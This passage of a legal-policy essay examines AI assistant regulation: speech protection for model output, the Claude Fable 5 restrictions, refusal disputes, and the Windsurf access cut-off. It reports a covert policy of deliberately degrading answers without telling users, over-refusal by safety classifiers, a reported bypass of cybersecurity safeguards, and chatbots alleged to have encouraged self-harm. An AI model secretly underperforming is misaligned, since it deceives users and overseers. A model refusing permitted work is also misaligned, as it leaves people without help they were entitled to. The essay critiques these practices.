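For AI assistants, *Turner* mainly helps operators. A law requiring a provider to sell API access to competing apps on equal terms would resemble the cable rule, since each app would reach its own users under its own name. A law requiring the assistant to mention credit unions whenever someone asked about a loan would be much harder to defend, because the provider would have to make its model write sentences it might not otherwise write. Officials who press providers to change the political views in their models' answers face the same constitutional limit as legislators.

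### Whether a model's words are speech

These limits matter only if the First Amendment protects what an assistant writes, and American courts have not settled that. TechFreedom, a think tank that supported Google in the Ohio appeal, argues that search engines have full First Amendment protection and that a state cannot remove it "simply by using the label ‘common carrier.’" The Cato Institute also sided with Google and described Ohio's request as government control over a private company's editorial judgments.

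On its face, TechFreedom's argument is even stronger for AI assistants. If a ranked list of other people's websites is speech, several paragraphs of original prose should be too. A provider also shapes that prose by choosing the training data, writing instructions about tone and forbidden subjects, and rewarding the model for some answers over others. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made a broader case in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), based partly on readers' rights. The First Amendment protects people's right to receive information as well as to express it, so a ban on truthful answers about debt would harm the woman with the loan offer even if nobody counted as the author of those answers.

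Peter Salib reached the opposite conclusion in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that a model's answers are not the company's own message. A newspaper editor knows what the paper is printing, but the people who build a model do not choose its individual answers and usually never see them. The model can also produce arguments for either side of almost any question. On this view, the right to receive information does little to protect these answers, because it normally depends on a speaker who wants to communicate.

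A federal court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk with invented characters. Garcia sued the company and others for negligence and for selling a defective product. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbots' words were protected speech, like video games and other expressive media. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead and declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She wrote that the company had pointed to similar media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January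 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

King's opinion, issued five months after that settlement, leans the other way because he treated a page that software assembles automatically as Google's own expression. Neither ruling binds the other court, and the two are compatible. Conway left the question open when deciding whether to dismiss a case at an early stage, while King had undisputed evidence of how Google ranks and filters results and did not need the First Amendment to reach his decision. King was also considering the kind of choices that *Moody* had already discussed.

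Providers may not want to win this argument completely, because the more firmly they insist that an assistant's answers are their own speech, the harder it becomes for them to argue that someone else is responsible when the answers are false or harmful. The First Amendment also does not protect fraud, so a provider that took a lender's money and told users its advice was independent could not defend the lie as editorial judgment.

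First Amendment protection for a refusal may depend on how the refusal came about. If a provider has a written policy against discussing suicide methods and trains its model to follow it, the refusal looks like the editorial choices that *Moody* protects. If the model declines to discuss credit card debt only because of a training quirk that nobody at the company intended or noticed, Barrett's doubt applies, and the provider has a weaker claim that the government is interfering with its speech. The user sees the same refusal in both cases, and only the provider has the records that could show its cause.

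## Claude Fable 5: refusals and hidden limits

When an assistant gives a poor answer, the user can rarely tell whether the model could not do better or the provider had limited it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and disclosed that it would limit the model on one subject without telling the user. Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days but kept the restriction.

### What Anthropic restricted

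Anthropic released the same model as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions, for selected organisations. Fable 5 works with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check for certain subjects. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier detected one of these, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

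Anthropic argued that the same skills can do good or harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Fable 5 could also predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic feared that this ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It also worried that developers in authoritarian countries would copy the model through distillation and release the copy without safeguards.

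Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, but expected them to affect fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Some users would encounter them far more often. In a test of programming tasks reported in Anthropic's safety document for the model, the *System Card* (2026), 20.9 percent of Fable's attempts triggered a refusal and went to Opus 4.8 instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the classifiers even caught the harmless question "What is protein?"

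A switch to Opus 4.8 probably made little difference to someone asking about protein, but it could matter a great deal for difficult work. On one set of hard programming problems, Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent.

### The limit users could not see

The system card described a fourth restriction that the announcement had left out. It covered requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Anthropic later rewrote the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The original said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that no other model would take over, so Fable itself would answer, but less effectively than it could.

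The card listed several ways Anthropic might do this: alter the request before the model processed it, shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction during processing, or change its behavior with a small amount of extra training. The card estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

Suppose an engineer at a small AI company asked Fable to speed up a program that trains a model on a thousand chips. Under the original policy, she might have received a plausible program that ran more slowly than it should have. She could have spent weeks looking for a mistake in her own work, or decided that a good idea did not work. If she had seen that her request was switched to Opus 4.8, she would at least have known to try another company's model.

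Anthropic gave two reasons in the original card. Recent models could speed up the development of their successors, and Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. In the revised card, Anthropic expanded on the first reason, saying it feared helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how serious this risk was. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later added a national security reason. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

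That last reason fits only part of the rule, because the restriction applied to a subject and so could affect an American university as easily as a Chinese chip company.

### The reversal

Criticism began within hours. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) collected objections from people who disagreed about much else in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who develops openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that medical researchers also build AI models and the limits could weaken Fable's help with cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

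Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters but treated the hidden limits as the damaging part. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase its lead.

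On 10 June Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. Requests caught by this filter would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. Software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation of the trade-off between visible and hidden filters. People can test a visible filter by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the filter has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden filter gives them no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, release it sooner and catch fewer innocent users by mistake. When Anthropic chose visibility instead, it warned that mistakes might become more common.

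This is an advantage of secrecy, but Anthropic had given it up in cybersecurity and biology, where someone who evaded the filter could do more immediate harm. It is hard to see why a filter on AI development needed more secrecy than one on bioweapons. All the harm from the hidden filter also fell on the few people it wrongly caught. They couldn't ask Anthropic to correct a mistake they didn't know about, and outsiders couldn't check the company's claim that such mistakes were rare.

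### The rules under Fable 5.2

Later in June, the U.S. government imposed export controls after a report that a user could get around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model had returned by 1 July with a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised to notify users whose requests it blocked.

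In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests, and that most of the benefit went to people who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design were still switched, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

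Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, follows the same pattern. Anthropic kept strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it invites organisations doing beneficial work in either field to apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes automatically to another model. Operators using the API get a refusal unless they have set up another model to take over, according to Anthropic's current help page.

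The restriction on frontier AI work also remains in place, but Anthropic now discloses it. The company's developer documentation lists it with cybersecurity and biology among the categories an API refusal can name. A refusal that fits none of the named categories comes without an explanation, so operators still do not always learn why a request failed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that the company applies the frontier AI filter to some of its less expensive models too. The page also explains how to turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses instead, and users can reword the message or choose a weaker model.

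Anthropic also charges for some requests that it refuses before the model produces any output, namely those blocked under its biology, distillation and frontier AI rules. It says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its filters made the fewest mistakes in these categories as of September 2026. The charge makes it more expensive to keep rewording a forbidden request. But a customer whose request is blocked by mistake pays without getting an answer, as if a railroad had refused a harmless box and kept the freight charge. Refunding mistaken charges would preserve most of the deterrent.

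### Refusal, notice and competitors

Federal communications law does not require Anthropic to answer every request, and even a common carrier could refuse dangerous cargo. A legislature that imposed a duty to serve would have to decide how broadly a provider could refuse. Anthropic's first biology filter was about as broad as the ban on outside devices that AT&T lost in *Carterfone*, but Anthropic had a better excuse. It says it could not yet reliably separate harmless questions from dangerous ones, and that waiting until it could would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Because this excuse gets weaker with time, a rule that allowed broad filters at launch but made providers justify them again after a few months would be better than either banning them or leaving them unrestricted.

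A duty to disclose refusals would be much lighter, because the provider could still refuse. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's reasons for not helping rivals legitimate but the concealment "a serious mistake". If the engineer in the earlier example is told about a refusal, she can take her work elsewhere. An honest researcher who is told can also complain, and Anthropic relied on such complaints to improve its filters.

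The best argument for an exception concerns people a provider suspects of planning serious harm. American banks may not tell a customer that they have reported him for suspicious transactions, since the warning would help him hide. An AI provider tracking a planned cyberattack could make the same argument. But a bank reports its suspicion to the government, while the original Fable policy required no report to anyone. A law could allow secrecy in such cases if the provider kept a record that a regulator could inspect. The exception need not cover everyone who asks how to train a model faster.

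Refusals to help competitors are the hardest to judge. Anthropic says that its ban on using Claude to build competing systems is standard in the industry. Nineteenth-century law often allowed companies to refuse to serve competitors. New York excused telegraph companies from carrying messages for a rival with a parallel line, and the U.S. Supreme Court let railroads exclude express companies from their trains. A model provider has a stronger motive to refuse than the telegraph companies or railroads had, because a rival could use its product to build a replacement.

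The rule serves both safety and profit, so outsiders cannot tell which motive produced it. Mowshowitz thinks a mixture of the two is still legitimate. Howard's objection offers a test of the safety motive. If Anthropic is worried that AI is advancing too quickly, its own use of the model adds to the danger. If it is worried about careless developers, a developer with good safeguards should be able to get an exemption, as biologists and security firms can. Without such an exemption, the rule would look more like an ordinary attempt to protect Anthropic's lead.

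### The Heartland Institute's website

Disputes about refusals become more heated when the customer suspects a political motive. In June 2026 a column in *The Blaze*, a conservative outlet, complained that Claude had refused to help with the website of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank best known for disputing mainstream climate science. The column compared the refusal to a power company cutting off a newspaper.

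One refusal is weak evidence of a policy, because a model can refuse a request and then accept the same request with slightly different wording. A better test would be to send identical requests many times on behalf of Heartland and an environmental group, then compare the results. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports very low rates of refusing harmless requests in its tests, including those for political bias. Those results suggest that the model does not generally refuse harmless requests, but an average across many prompts cannot show what happened to one customer.

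The comparison with electricity depends on what Heartland wanted. If it asked Claude to repair a broken menu, refusing because of its opinions would resemble cutting off the power, since the work had nothing to do with them. If it asked for articles disputing climate science, Claude would have to write the argument. The First Amendment protects some suppliers of custom writing from having to do that. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because she would be expressing a message she rejected. Whether a company can claim the same protection for text its model generates is unsettled.

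The comparison also exaggerates the harm. A newspaper without electricity cannot print, whereas a think tank can use another assistant or hire a web designer. But if all the leading assistants refused the same customers, Heartland's position would be closer to the newspaper's.

A duty to serve would help an organisation like Heartland only if the law prohibited refusals based on political opinion. Federal civil rights law does not protect customers from such refusals, although a few cities' laws do. Given Arthur Mitchell's experience on the railways, a legislature would do better to name political opinion explicitly than to rely on a general ban. It could limit the rule to tasks such as repairing a menu, where the provider would not be expressing anyone's views.

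### The Pentagon and "all lawful" uses

Anthropic also had a dispute with the U.S. government over Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful" purposes. Anthropic declined, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, because the proposed language would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which restricted military agencies' and defence contractors' use of its products.

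Anthropic went to court, and in March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case. In June Secretary of War Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request to change the designation, and Quiroz-Gutierrez described the court battle as unresolved.

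A requirement to allow "all lawful" uses closely resembles a carrier's duty. A railroad could not refuse to carry soldiers on the ground that its directors opposed the war. If Anthropic owed such a duty, it would have had to show that its two exceptions were reasonable rules. The Pentagon could have replied that the law already determines which surveillance and weapons are allowed. Anthropic could have answered that a model may be too unreliable to control a weapon even where the law permits one. That argument has some support in the old law, since a carrier could refuse cargo that its vehicles could not carry safely. It is less convincing for surveillance, because the fear there is that the model would work well.

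Heartland and the Pentagon differ most in what each could do after a refusal. A think tank can complain or go elsewhere, while the government can also use its power over contractors to punish the company. The principle that limited the prosecutor's threat in *Carlin* also protects a provider when officials use threats to make it serve them. But it does not require the government to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, and the hard legal question is when a refusal to buy becomes a punishment.

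Anthropic at least refused the Pentagon openly, so both sides knew what they disagreed about. If it had accepted the contract and quietly weakened the model's performance on surveillance, the military might have relied on bad results without knowing why they were bad.

### Lawsuits over answers

While supporters of a duty to serve want assistants to refuse less, many of the people now suing AI companies say the assistants should have refused more. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after a similar suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped people plan suicide or violence or failed to discourage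 them from it. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

Older law often avoided this conflict by limiting the liability of companies that had a duty to accept what customers sent, as it did for libellous telegrams and for nitroglycerine shipped without the carrier's knowledge. An AI provider has a weaker claim to such limits because its own model writes the answer.

In most cases a provider could meet both the duty to serve and the duty of care. An innkeeper had to admit travellers and also look after them properly. Likewise, a law could require a provider to accept a teenager as a customer without requiring its assistant to explain methods of suicide when she asks. The duty to serve would cover access to the assistant, and liability would cover the care taken with each reply. The assistant could refuse to describe a method and direct her to help instead, which would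 be the kind of reasonable limit that carriers' duties have always allowed.

The conflict is sharper for ordinary advice that can do harm when it is wrong. The woman with $8,000 of credit card debt may sue if she takes a bad loan because an assistant recommended it, but she has no answer to blame if the assistant declines to discuss the loan and she takes it anyway. A provider that worries only about lawsuits will therefore refuse too often. The harm from those refusals is spread among people who never find out what a good answer would have told them. Fable's early biology filter gives a sense of that harm, since for two months it sent many people with questions about their symptoms or test results to a weaker model.

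A legislature could reduce the pressure to refuse by protecting providers from liability if they took reasonable care, for example by testing their models' financial advice and correcting known faults. This would be fairer than immunity for every answer, because a provider that ignored evidence of harm would still have to pay. But for most kinds of AI advice, no profession or regulator has yet defined "reasonable care."

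Liability and a duty of notice support each other more than either supports a duty to serve. A provider that secretly weakened its answers would be choosing to give users worse advice while letting them rely on it. If someone came to harm as a result, the provider's records would show that it had weakened the answer deliberately. An open refusal carries much less risk of liability.

### The FTC and "suppression"

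The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement on AI "suppression". The statement would explain how the agency interprets the existing federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but would not create a new duty.

A practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Fable's hidden limits come close to meeting this definition. An engineer choosing a model would want to know that it gives deliberately poor help with her kind of work. Anthropic could reply that it disclosed the practice in the system card, but few customers read 319 pages before subscribing, and the Commission has long held that fine print does not correct a misleading impression. Even a customer who knew of the policy could not tell which of her answers it had affected.

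The test for unfairness is stricter in one respect, because the practice must cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Users cannot avoid a limit they cannot detect, which counts against the hidden version. Anthropic would point to the benefit of slowing reckless developers, and the Commission would have to weigh the effect on a few hundredths of a percent of traffic against a danger whose severity the company called uncertain. The visible version would be much easier to defend, because a customer who sees the notice can switch providers.

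The word "suppression" could also cover much more than hidden limits. If it included open refusals, the Commission would be deciding which subjects an assistant must discuss, and so imposing something like a carrier's duty in the name of consumer protection. If it included answers that officials consider politically slanted, the Commission would run into the First Amendment limit described in *Moody*. The Commission has a stronger legal basis when it compares what a provider promised with what it delivered. A company that advertised help with any lawful website and then refused to help a think tank because of its opinions could face a deception claim, and no official would have to decide whether the think tank was right about the climate.

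## Windsurf and AI neutrality: who must be served

In the dispute over Fable 5, customers who disliked the restrictions could still buy access to Claude. A year earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was going to buy the coding company. Windsurf was an operator, a business customer whose product ran on models from Anthropic and other providers. Its case is now the main example in a proposal to make model providers treat such customers equally.

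### Less than a week's notice

Windsurf sold a tool that writes and edits software on a programmer's instructions. By April 2025 it was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and OpenAI had begun talks to buy it for $3 billion. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) date the first reports of an agreement to 5 May 2025.

On 3 June Windsurf told its users that Anthropic was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought the company. Windsurf could get some capacity from other companies that run Claude, but not enough to meet demand.

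People on Windsurf's free plan or a trial lost these models unless they supplied their own API key, which meant opening an account with Anthropic and paying it directly. Subscribers kept them but faced possible shortages, and they too needed their own key for the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to switch. Press reports cited by Ramzanali and Rajan describe frustrated users, some of whom left for competing tools.

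Anthropic first said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after Windsurf's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said more directly, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. But OpenAI did not own Windsurf, and no one had confirmed the sale, as Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out despite its headline.

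OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's leaders and license its technology, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest. Cognition's deal became public on 14 July, and by 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests that capacity was the lesser reason, since Anthropic was able to supply Windsurf within days of the OpenAI deal ending.

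Ramzanali and Rajan suspect that competition was another motive, since Windsurf was a rival to Claude Code, the coding tool Anthropic had launched in February 2025. That may have made the decision easier, but it probably wasn't the main cause, because Cursor, a larger rival, continued to use Claude. The difference between the two companies in June was Windsurf's expected owner.

Anthropic was also still willing to serve Windsurf's users directly. The railroads in the *Express Cases* had taken the same position when they offered to carry the express companies' parcels but not the companies themselves. In both disputes, customers could still get the service, but the intermediary lost its role in providing it.

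Anthropic's contracts give it wide freedom to do this again. Its commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service". Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) notes that this wording covers applications as well as models, so it could apply to any coding, legal or financial product once Anthropic sells one of its own. The corresponding terms it quotes from Google and OpenAI mention only competing models, a restriction that may be standard in the industry.

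Anthropic has since cut off two other companies. In August 2025 it ended OpenAI's access, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was using Claude through Cursor to help develop its own model. Both companies make models that compete with Claude, whereas Windsurf mainly bought models.

### The sample statute

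Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to pass a neutrality law for foundation models and have drafted one. Its main rule, modelled on section 202 of the Communications Act, prohibits "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. The rule covers prices, speed, usage limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can get.

The rule also covers customers with financial ties to the provider. OpenAI's investment fund, for example, has put money into Harvey, a company that makes software for lawyers and uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has a reason to give Harvey faster service than other legal start-ups, and Ramzanali and Rajan say no current law stops it. Under their rule, OpenAI could still sell a faster service at a higher price, but it would have to let Harvey's competitors buy it too.

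The draft adds several prohibitions. A provider could not require customers to buy an unrelated product along with the model, or charge them for switching to another model or using several at once. It could not give its affiliates priority access to scarce computing power. The Federal Trade Commission has already found that a large cloud company put a start-up behind a favoured AI partner in the queue for chips. A provider also could not use confidential information from an operator's app to compete with that app. If a budgeting app's requests revealed which features its customers liked, the provider could not use that information to copy those features.

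The disclosure rules would require a provider to publish all its prices and discounts, and its policies on denying service and on quality, including who gets priority. These rules are weaker than those for railroad tariffs, because the draft does not require the provider to charge exactly the published price. Like the *Lincoln Daily Call* in its case against Western Union, an operator might also struggle to prove that it was being treated worse than a competitor.

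The draft makes exceptions for companies controlled by a hostile foreign government and for those on federal sanctions or security lists. Providers could also comply with court orders and other laws. A further exception should let them act against fraud and security threats, but it lists protecting against malicious activity among the things the law does not "require" providers to do. Read literally, this excuses providers from having to stop criminals but does not permit them to refuse criminals service. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend to permit this, since they call refusing terrorists and slowing down spammers legitimate. A court could reach the same result by finding such refusals reasonable, but Congress should fix the wording.

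The draft's definition of a foundation model is too broad. It includes any AI component that uses statistical or similar techniques to turn inputs into outputs, so it covers a small company's spam filter as well as GPT-5. The draft also sets no minimum size for providers, so a start-up with one customer would have the same duties as Google.

The draft is less strict in two respects than the law governing telephone companies. It does not require reasonable prices, so a provider that overcharged everyone equally would comply. It also does not require providers to offer a model to outside businesses, so a provider could avoid most of these duties by keeping its best model for its own products.

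### Would it have protected Windsurf?

Ramzanali and Rajan say that Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off under their rule. That depends on whether Windsurf was "similarly situated" to customers such as Cursor, and the draft does not define that phrase. Both companies wanted the same models for the same kind of product. Anthropic would have replied that Windsurf's situation was different because it was about to join Anthropic's main competitor.

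Windsurf would have had the better argument in June 2025. In the *Call* case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted price differences only if they reflected differences in the service, and OpenAI's wish to buy Windsurf did not make it more expensive to serve. Anthropic's position would have been stronger if the sale had gone through, because it could have feared that OpenAI would learn from Claude's answers or from how Windsurf's customers used the model. But Anthropic could forbid such uses by including the same term in every operator's contract.

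The same question may arise over Cursor. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (May 2026) wrote that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, was likely to buy Cursor. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to keep selling Claude to a coding company owned by a competitor. A clearer law could let providers refuse customers who use a model to build a competing model, but require providers to serve customers who build competing applications. This would match the terms that Google and OpenAI already use. It would allow what Anthropic did to xAI but not what it did to Windsurf.

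The capacity argument exposes a gap in the draft. If computing power was short, Anthropic chose to take it from Windsurf rather than from Claude Code. Ramzanali and Rajan say neutrality should extend to a provider's "own uses", but their statutory text refers to customers and persons with ties to the provider. Claude Code is neither, because it is Anthropic's own product. The railroads exploited a similar gap in the commodities clause by changing who owned the coal. A neutrality law would need to state that a provider's own products count as customers.

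The draft also contains no provision on notice. Both the decision and its speed hurt Windsurf, which had no time to arrange capacity elsewhere. Ninety days' notice in early June would have run until early September, by which time OpenAI had dropped out and Anthropic had restored direct access. A notice period would also be easy to enforce, because a court would only have to count the days.

A neutrality law for operators would benefit individual users mostly indirectly. Windsurf's customers would have kept Claude, and more competition might give everyone better apps. But the woman with $8,000 of credit card debt can already use ChatGPT, and the law would not affect what it tells her about the 14 percent loan. The law might help her find a budgeting app that runs on the same model and earns nothing from lenders, if someone builds one and she knows to look for it.

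### Different tools for different layers

Neutrality is one part of a larger programme that Ganesh Sitaraman has developed with Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into four layers, each dependent on those below it. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on a model, which runs in a data centre full of specialised chips. They find that a few large companies control the lower layers, and they propose remedies suited to each layer.

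| Layer | Remedies that Narechania and Sitaraman suggest |
|---|---|
| Chips | Subsidies that help new manufacturers; equal service to customers while chips are scarce |
| Cloud computing | Separation from models and applications; equal access at published prices; easier switching; a public or cooperative cloud |
| Models | Equal access for application developers; a common API; shared training and public data |
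| Applications | More competition in the layers below, or rules on quality where one company dominates |

Their most drastic remedy is *structural separation*, which bars a company from certain lines of business. They would consider applying it to cloud computing, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI companies and also offer their own models. Their precedent is the commodities clause. A regulator can tell whether a cloud company sells AI models much more easily than whether it gives its own models faster service, so they regard equal-access rules on their own as a second-best answer to favouritism.

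Separating models from applications would not have solved Windsurf's problem. Even if the law had barred Anthropic from selling Claude Code, Anthropic would still have been reluctant to supply OpenAI. Narechania and Sitaraman similarly note that a separated company can still choose its customers, so it may also need a duty of equal access. Separation would also have major drawbacks. Brookings argues that it "makes no sense" to keep model developers out of applications, because they have skills that benefit customers, especially in coding. A strict rule would force OpenAI to give up ChatGPT.

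A common API, like the standard interfaces Lawrence suggests, would have helped Windsurf more. Windsurf had already partly protected itself by offering models from several companies.

Proposals for public and cooperative ownership would instead add a supplier and leave the existing ones free to choose whom they serve. A university that could not afford commercial prices might rent time on a government cloud, or run a cloud jointly with other universities. A government cloud would be expensive to build. A white paper from March 2026, described in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that if AI investment collapsed, Congress could convert abandoned data centres into a public cloud. Someone refused by private companies would benefit from this or any other public service only if it ran a model good enough for her purpose.

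Sitaraman returned to the subject in October 2026 with an essay on what makes a business a utility. One feature it lists is that customers usually cannot trade the service among themselves. A baker refused by one mill can buy flour from another baker, but a passenger cannot store up train journeys and resell them. Access to a model is similar, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to resell it without approval. Windsurf could turn only to the few companies that Anthropic allowed to run Claude.

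Sitaraman also objects to the idea that utility regulation sets consumers against business. Many of its rules protect one business from another, and some are meant to speed an industry's growth. A factory owner is more willing to invest in machines if she can count on electricity at a fair price. Ramzanali and Rajan make the same argument for start-ups that build on AI models. This is plausible, but forced sharing can also weaken a provider's incentive to build better models. Requiring equal access at a price the provider chooses weakens that incentive much less than a price cap would.

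### Several rivals and similar models

The main objection to all these proposals is that AI providers already face competition. Windsurf promoted Gemini when it lost most of its Claude capacity, and by November 2025 it offered more than 20 models, including some from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Ohio refiners had fewer railroads to choose from. Brookings, which favours a neutrality rule, concedes that cutting off a competitor may not work when equally capable models are available elsewhere.

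The leading models are also becoming more alike in their abilities, according to a 2025 report by the investor Mary Meeker that Brookings cites. Meeker argued that any well-funded competitor could quickly copy an innovation. Sellers of near-identical products usually have to compete on price, so if a regulator spent a year setting a fair price for a model, the market price might already be lower by the time it finished.

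That is a good argument against rate regulation, but a weaker one against a ban on discrimination. An operator competes with other operators, so it cares about its costs relative to theirs. If a provider charged one coding company twice as much as another, the first would be at a disadvantage even if both prices were falling. A low price also does not make up for a weaker model, because programmers want the best one they can get and may leave a coding tool that cannot offer it.

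Operators can also turn to *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the model works. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer cannot switch it off. Brookings cites GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which came close to American models at coding in early 2026 and cost much less. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that such models will be enough, because some licences restrict how people may use them and most operators would have to run them on computers rented from the same few cloud companies. They also compare open models with the Firefox browser, whose best ideas its larger competitors absorbed. But Firefox did not need to be the most popular browser to be useful to people who disliked the others. Similarly, an open model gives an operator a minimum level of service that no provider can take away.

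The available figures show a market with few sellers. In late 2025 Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27, Google 21 and Meta 8. Antitrust officials often measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the results, which gives about 2,830 for these four alone. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The shares come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in showing it ahead. They also leave out subscriptions to products like ChatGPT, so they describe the market for operators, not individual users.

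Menlo's figures also support the other side. OpenAI had half of this market at the end of 2023 but lost its lead within two years, so it did not have a secure monopoly. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which one provider after another dominates for the few months when its model is clearly the best. During those months, the leading provider can treat operators much as a lasting monopolist would. Ramzanali and Rajan add that an early lead can grow, particularly if models begin to improve themselves.

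Windsurf's experience supports the first part of this reply. Its direct supply was restricted for about six weeks, which was long enough to lose some users in a market where they can change tools in an afternoon. But Ramzanali and Rajan go too far when they suggest that a serial monopoly may be riskier for operators than an ordinary one. An operator that offends the current leader can hope for a better offer from the next one, which a shipper who offended the only railroad in town could not do.

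Competition among three large sellers also protects operators only if the sellers behave differently from one another. All three reserve the right to refuse some competitors and now sell applications themselves. If each decided to protect its coding tool, an independent coding company could be left with only open models. But so far, other providers have been eager to take the customers Anthropic turned away.

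Competition therefore matters more for some duties than for others. Price regulation is hard to justify while three or more companies are competing for customers. Equal treatment has never depended as much on monopoly, since an innkeeper had to admit travellers even if there was another inn across the road. For AI, it makes sense on balance to start with notice, published terms and a ban on discriminatory cut-offs by the largest providers. Those duties would be a small burden if competition remained strong and would already be in place if it weakened.

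### Europe's Digital Markets Act

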